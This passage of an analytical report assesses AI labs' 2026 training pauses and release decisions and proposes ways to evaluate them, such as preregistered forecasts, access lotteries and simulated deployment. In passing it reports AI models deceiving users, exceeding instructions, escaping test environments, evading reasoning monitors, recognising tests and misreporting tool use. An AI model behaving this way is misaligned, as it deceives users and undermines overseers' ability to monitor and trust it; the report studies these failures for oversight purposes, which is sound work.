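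Regression to the mean makes repairs look more effective than they are, but growing capability can have the opposite effect. The example assumes the average stays at one incident a month. If new models raise the average to two, useful repairs might only bring it back to one, and an evaluator who correctly allowed for luck would conclude that the repairs did nothing. Two incidents are far too few to separate these effects.

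The flaws that OpenAI found and fixed during the second pause are better evidence of a benefit. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. The new version made software outside OpenAI safer too. OpenAI might have found the flaw without pausing its training, though, since in August it was already investing in continuous tests of its defences.

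The pause itself added protection while staff made the repairs. That benefit is probably small when a pause is short. If serious incidents happened once every two months during normal training, two weeks without training would prevent about a quarter of an incident on average. Most of the value of a short pause therefore has to come from repairs that still work after training resumes.

### What GPT-6.2 reveals about dropping GPT-6.1

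OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compares the November models with GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. The last two results in the table come from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
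| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Telling the user about obstacles, such as a missing file | Worse in two tests |
| Signs of knowing that it was being tested | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at evading them in some tests |

The decrease in improper actions is encouraging, since GPT-6.1's willingness to exceed its instructions was one reason for dropping it. However, the increased recognition of tests makes this result harder to interpret. The other changes are mostly for the worse. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce failures to report obstacles, but they protect only Codex users.

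The poorer reporting is awkward for OpenAI because accurate reporting had been one of its concerns about GPT-6.1. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, explained that accurate reporting includes telling users which actions an agent couldn't complete. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse at this than GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have judged the later model more leniently, and comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 can't show which is true.

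Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 fails to mention an obstacle in 5% of tasks, GPT-6.1 in 15% and GPT-6.2 in 7%. To judge the cancellation, we need to compare GPT-6, which customers used in October, with GPT-6.1, which they would have used otherwise. The cancellation kept the failure rate at 5% instead of 15%. That benefit would end in November if OpenAI would have replaced GPT-6.1 with GPT-6.2 then anyway. Comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 makes OpenAI look as though it went backwards, but it doesn't measure the effect of the cancellation.

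A better score for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-6.1 wouldn't prove that OpenAI had learned to train safer models. Regression to the mean affects successive models as well as successive months. If models trained in the same way deceive testers 10% of the time on average, one model does so 20% of the time, and the correlation between one model and the next is 0.3, then

expected score of the next model = 10% + 0.3 × (20% − 10%) = 13%

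A developer that drops its worst model will therefore usually get a better one next time, even if it doesn't improve its methods. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford raised a related concern in the same collection of reactions, that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

Dropping GPT-6.1 still looks like a good decision, because OpenAI had test results showing a problem and customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade. How much harm it prevented is unknown. Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the information released by then didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Cancelling a release also doesn't limit what a model might do inside the company, where both the July and September incidents began.

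### Rivals, laws and lost time

OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic's decision to disclose its pause, but probably not its decision to pause. OpenAI announced its own pause days after Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Anthropic disclosed its pause 13 days after that announcement. But if Anthropic's "several weeks" were at least three, and the pause was over when the company disclosed it, it must have begun by about 10 August, before OpenAI's announcement.

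The two companies also shared some reasons for pausing. Each had just learned of serious incidents involving its own models, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. To test this, an evaluator would need to know whether managers decided to pause before the letter began circulating. Similar incidents at other companies evidently did not always lead to an announced pause. Johnson writes that models from Google and Meta had also escaped test environments, but in early September Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause.

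The pauses can't have caused the first legislative response, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, members of Congress introduced the bill in July, before either company announced a pause. The Hugging Face incident had already happened by then and is a much better explanation for the bill.

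Voluntary pauses might even weaken the case for a law. After Asilomar, some scientists hoped self-regulation would have that effect. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and wants governments to set enforceable rules. By contrast, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps in his November essay as a start on the legislation he wants.

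The pauses did not noticeably slow OpenAI's releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as releasing models at "breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after OpenAI announced the first pause, and two more GPT-6 models followed that month. We can't tell whether these models would have come out sooner without the pause. OpenAI says its new security standards substantially delayed frontier research, and those delays may show up only in later models.

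Developers can also recover lost time. Suppose a 14-day pause interrupts a project with 100 days of work left. If staff use the pause to prepare and then work 10% faster, the remaining work takes 91 days, so the project finishes only five days late. Continued research similarly recovers some of Anthropic's six weeks, which is why Lifland estimated that they delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

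### Too small, too costly or for show

Amodei thinks that developers must slow down at this stage, but he rejects a complete stop because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland calls the November measures a step in the right direction but doubts that the world is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

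Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, though he was criticising Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, not the training delay. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h instead of stopping. Amodei and Häggström could agree on how much time each measure gains and still reach opposite verdicts, because Häggström compares Anthropic's choices with stopping altogether, while Amodei considers stopping infeasible.

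Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that copied everything Anthropic did in November would still be too dangerous.

Pauses could also do harm by giving less careful developers time to catch up. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the next model came out a full six weeks late and Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. But if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic gives up almost none of its lead and gains almost no time. It is hard to argue both that the delay is trivial and that it hands China the lead. Even a delay that gains little time could still be useful, because better security would be in place before there were new weights to steal.

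Others suspect that the pauses were promotional. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan observes that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1. But The Wall Street Journal had already reported the decision, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

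A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training. If so, it would not have started pretraining in November anyway, and the safety decision delayed nothing. Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision could show whether this was the case. Another reader replied that faking such a public commitment would be risky because an insider would probably expose it. That risk makes an outright fake less likely, but it doesn't rule out a real delay that was convenient for other reasons.

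### Claims that are too recent to judge

Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, so in early December nobody can assess its results. Checking several claims about the earlier decisions also requires more time or evidence that the companies have not published.

| Claim | Why it is too early to judge | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks | Pretraining is due to start in January | The actual start date |
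| The delay made Anthropic's next model safer | The model does not exist yet | Alignment and security tests from before and after the delay |
| Anthropic's delay led rivals to slow down | They have had only days to respond | Rivals' training schedules from before and after 30 November |
| OpenAI's second round of repairs worked | Training resumed only two months ago | Repeated break-out tests, including with stronger models |
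| GPT-6.2 is safer in use than GPT-6.1 would have been | GPT-6.2 came out only in November | GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, and records of GPT-6.2's behaviour in use |
| The pauses led to stricter laws | The newly elected Congress has not yet met | Testimony or drafts in which lawmakers cite the pauses |

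## How could the next decision be made easier to judge?

Much of the evidence missing from these cases would have been easy to collect when the companies made their decisions. In 2022 Anthropic must have had some idea of when it could launch Claude, and in August 2026 OpenAI knew which training runs it was about to start. If the companies had written this information down and given an outsider a copy, evaluators would not have to reconstruct it from news reports.

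### What to write down beforehand

Medical researchers already use preregistration, recording a study's main measure and planned analysis before they see any results, so they can't pick whichever measure looks best afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large government-funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when advance registration was not yet the practice, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials, which had registered. Other research practices changed too, but the drop suggests that some of the earlier successes depended on choosing the measure after seeing the results.

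A pacing decision needs a fuller record than a drug trial because it has no comparison group to show what the alternative would have done. The developer has to state the option it rejected and what it expects under each option, with a probability and a date for each prediction. It also has to name the measures it will check and the condition for ending the delay. Without that condition, the developer can end the delay whenever it suits the business and call the result a success.

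Anthropic's announcement of its training delay contains part of such a record. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But Anthropic has not published the level of security or alignment that would satisfy it, so almost any result in January would fit the announcement.

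Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped with this, while Constantin lists the repairs as a step separate from the delay. A list of the repairs Anthropic had scheduled before the delay would show how many it would have made anyway.

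### A record for a six-week delay

Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model on 1 March 2027, but testers can get past its safeguards against hacking in 30% of attempts. The developer decides to wait six weeks and files this record on 20 February. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release on 12 April |
| Alternative rejected | Release on 1 March and repair the safeguards while people use the model |
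| Main measure | Share of 500 new attempts by outside testers that get past the safeguards |
| Target | 10% or less by 12 April |
| Chance of meeting the target | 80% with the delay, 35% without it |
| Serious misuse cases expected by 12 October | 4 with the delay, 7 without it |
| Chance that a rival releases a comparable model by 12 April | 30% with the delay, 25% without it |
| Condition for ending the delay | The target is met; otherwise two more weeks, then a new test |
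| Latest date | 10 May, when the board must release the model, cancel it or file a new record |

On 12 April the testers get past the safeguards in 8% of attempts, so the developer releases the model. It would be wrong to give the delay all the credit, because the developer had put the chance of meeting the target without it at 35%. If the forecasts were accurate, and the delay could only have helped, the chance that the delay made the difference is

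(80% − 35%) / 80% ≈ 56%

By October there have been five serious misuse cases, and the developer had expected seven without the delay. This suggests that the delay prevented two, but that estimate depends on the forecast of seven being accurate. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. If cases follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly five is about 16% when the average is four and about 13% when it is seven.

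The record is still useful because an evaluator can check the forecast of seven against the developer's earlier models, and the developer can't raise the forecast to 20 after the event.

### Forecasts for the option not taken

The 80% and the 35% are conditional forecasts, so each applies only if the developer makes a particular choice. OpenAI asked for forecasts like these before it released GPT-4. If a developer filed a dozen forecasts with every major decision, evaluators would soon have enough to check whether events it called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

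The scoring rule should reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. As with the GPT-4 forecasts, nobody can score the forecast for the rejected option, which here is the 35% forecast.

Accurate conditional forecasts can still be badly misleading about the effect of a delay. Suppose that, before safety testing begins, a model is equally likely to turn out dangerous or safe, and everyone knows that the developer usually delays dangerous models.

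| Model | Chance that the developer delays it | Chance of a serious attack if delayed | Chance of a serious attack if not delayed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| Tame | 10% | 2% | 4% |

Delay halves the risk for both kinds of model. But a delay is also a sign that the tests went badly, so a perfect forecaster would give these answers:

chance of an attack if the developer delays = 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 18%

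chance of an attack if it does not = 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% ≈ 8%

Delaying every such model would reduce the average risk from 22% to 11%, but subtracting 8% from 18% makes the delay look as though it adds 10 percentage points of risk. The model's danger is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the decision and the result. Scoring doesn't fix the problem, because 18% and 8% are the answers with the best scores.

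One remedy is to ask people for the forecasts after they have seen the test results. For a dangerous model they would answer 20% and 40%, which gives the right effect. This works only if the forecasters know everything relevant that influenced the decision, so employees or embedded evaluators would be better placed than outsiders.

A lottery is more reliable because it makes the decision independent of the danger. A company could toss a coin between releasing a model in March or in April when the arguments for each are evenly balanced, or draw lots to decide who gets access first. No responsible company would use a coin toss to decide whether to release a model it believes to be dangerous.

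### Access by lottery

Governments sometimes introduce a programme in some places before others, choosing the order at random. Mexico's Progresa paid poor families whose children attended school and had health checks. For the evaluation, 320 villages drawn at random from 506 started in 1998, and the other 186 waited more than a year. Economists could compare the two groups during the wait, and every village eventually joined. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design when several groups start one after another in random order.

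AI developers already give access in steps, so they would mainly need to randomise the order.

| Who gets access in random order | What the comparison can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Changes in ordinary use, such as dependence on a chatbot | Determined attackers can open another account |
| Regions | Harm that stays local, such as fraud in one language | There are few regions, and people can get round the limits |
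| Software projects | Serious flaws that maintainers find and repair | Projects share code, so repairs spread |

Software projects look the most promising. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and it could have let a random half of them start six weeks before the others. Suppose the number of serious flaws repaired in that time varies between organisations with a standard deviation of 10, and early access adds six repairs on average. The number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, is

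n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 6² ≈ 44

That is a realistic number, unlike the thousands of decisions needed to detect a small change in the risk of catastrophe. Organisations that share a lot of code would have to enter the lottery as a single unit, which would raise the number needed.

None of these lotteries can measure the effect on rivals, because a competitor's hurried release reaches both the early and the late group. To judge that effect, evaluators still have to rely on release schedules, internal documents and forecasts.

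The ethical objection to a lottery is that it leaves some people unprotected for the sake of research. A hospital that draws a late place might suffer an attack that early access would have prevented. The usual reply is that a lottery is fair when a developer has to limit access anyway and doesn't know who would benefit most. The developer can give access first to hospitals and very widely used software, outside the lottery, and end the trial early if the benefit becomes obvious. It should also immediately tell owners about any flaw it already knows of in their software, whatever place they have drawn. This reply is good but incomplete, because an attack on a waiting project also harms the project's users, who never agreed to take part, so the waits should be short.

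### Simulating a release

A developer can also estimate how a model would have behaved after release without releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method for this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then counted several kinds of bad behaviour in the replies, such as hateful content and deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. After the new model's release, the researchers repeated the count on its real conversations and compared the results.

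The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. When a type of bad behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of behaviour that OpenAI also tested with a standard set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%. The simulated conversations also looked more like real use. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

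Predicting the exact rate was harder, and most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to reduce.

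OpenAI could use the same method to judge its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. It would have GPT-6.1 write new replies in conversations customers had with GPT-6 in October. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6.1 deceives the user in 30 of every 100,000 simulated replies, while GPT-6 did so in 10 of every 100,000 real ones. The cancellation would then seem to have prevented 20 deceptive replies per 100,000.

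To check the simulation, OpenAI should also have GPT-6 rewrite its own replies. If that gives 5 cases per 100,000 instead of the true 10, the simulation misses half of them. If it also misses half of GPT-6.1's cases, the true rate for GPT-6.1 would be 60, and the cancellation prevented 50 cases per 100,000.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to observing the counterfactual, but it covers only the model's behaviour. Users, and especially attackers, might have asked GPT-6.1 for different things. OpenAI also worried most about GPT-6.1's behaviour as an agent, which is harder to simulate because an agent changes files and websites as it works. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses an agent gets from its tools. When that model had enough background information, a judge based on GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at telling the imitations from real responses.

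Simulations are still likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Investigators can also replay a single incident under changed conditions. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. It found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested.

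### Who could check the record

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could check much of this. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. METR could use this access to check whether Anthropic had really planned to start pretraining in November.

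In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A scope that covers a model's behaviour but leaves out training schedules and release plans could seriously limit the assessments' use in judging pacing decisions.

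Another concern is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also concedes that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

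Evaluators also need incident reports, because they can't check a forecast of four misuse cases if nobody has to report the cases. Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents involving the model. Each assessment would be a dated document from before the decision. It would describe the risk of going ahead but not necessarily the risk of the rejected alternative, so lawmakers would have to require an assessment of the alternative too.

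Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator and a system of evaluations, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would deal with the funding problem. None of the three proposals is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

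### Testing the 14-day wait

Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training. This promise is a good candidate for an advance record because Amodei calls it an experiment, the company will repeat it with each such model, and several people have already published predictions.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The two estimates aren't independent, since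 both come from versions of the same forecasting model by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Häggström gets a delay of 84 days by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits, which he considers optimistic.

Measuring Anthropic's overall progress probably won't settle this. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Suppose Anthropic finishes a frontier model every 120 days. Even if all research stopped for 14 of those days, progress would slow by only 12%, from 1.9 to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is well inside the interval.

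More specific data would help, starting with the dates on which Anthropic finished training its earlier models and first used them for research. If staff normally spent 10 days testing a model first, the rule adds only four days to the wait. Computer logs could show whether anyone broke the rule, although evaluators would have to decide what counts as research aimed at improving capabilities. For example, a tool that a safety team builds with the new model might also speed up other teams.

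Anthropic could use a small lottery to measure how the 14-day wait affects research speed. When the 14 days are over, a randomly chosen half of its research teams would get the new model at once, and the other half would get it a week later. The difference in completed experiments would show how much work a week's access adds, and therefore roughly how much the 14 days hold back. Because teams share results, the difference would understate the effect. The ethical objection to a lottery is weak here, because only Anthropic's own researchers would have to wait.

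Evaluators need to know what staff discover during the wait to judge whether it makes anyone safer. Anthropic could already list the serious problems it found in earlier models and count the days between the end of training and each discovery. If most came to light within two weeks, a 14-day wait would catch them before the model helped to build its successor. If most took 30 to 60 days, that would support the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law. In the advance record for the next model, Anthropic could then predict how many problems the wait will catch and state how much it will lengthen the wait if the prediction is wrong.

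### Gaming and secrecy

A developer that expects outsiders to check a measure has a reason to choose an easy one, or to train its model on problems that resemble the test. Both would be harder if outside testers chose some of the measures and wrote new tests each time.

Thresholds also give companies an incentive to present borderline results favourably. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate only slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement matched the central estimate but hid how close it was to two, so an advance record should require companies to report the full range of estimates.

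Even honest researchers change their plans, so each amendment needs a date. Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They revised the forecasts in April, before seeing the results, and corrected two errors afterwards. In the comparison with OpenAI's standard test, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the method had no advantage) was 0.13 under the first version, 0.006 under the second and 0.047 under the third. A reader who saw only the second would be far too confident. All three versions are public, so readers can judge the changes, and the researchers say the last version should not count as confirmation.

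Candid records also create legal risks. A company that writes down a 40% chance of a serious attack and releases the model anyway gives future plaintiffs strong evidence against it. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. Liability could therefore push companies towards vague forecasts. But a detailed record would also help a careful company defend itself, and if the law required one, keeping a vague record would be a legal risk too.

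Commercial secrecy is the harder objection. Evaluators need to know about training schedules and security weaknesses, but publishing this information could help rivals or attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing such information to evaluators instead of the public. The public then has to trust the evaluators' conclusions, and in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, the public did not have most of the key evidence.

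Delayed publication would solve part of the problem, since a training schedule loses most of its commercial value within a year or two. Until then, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of its record, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that nobody could alter the text unnoticed. But a company could still file ten contradictory records and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, an outside registry would have to publish how many records each company files and require the company to reveal all of them.
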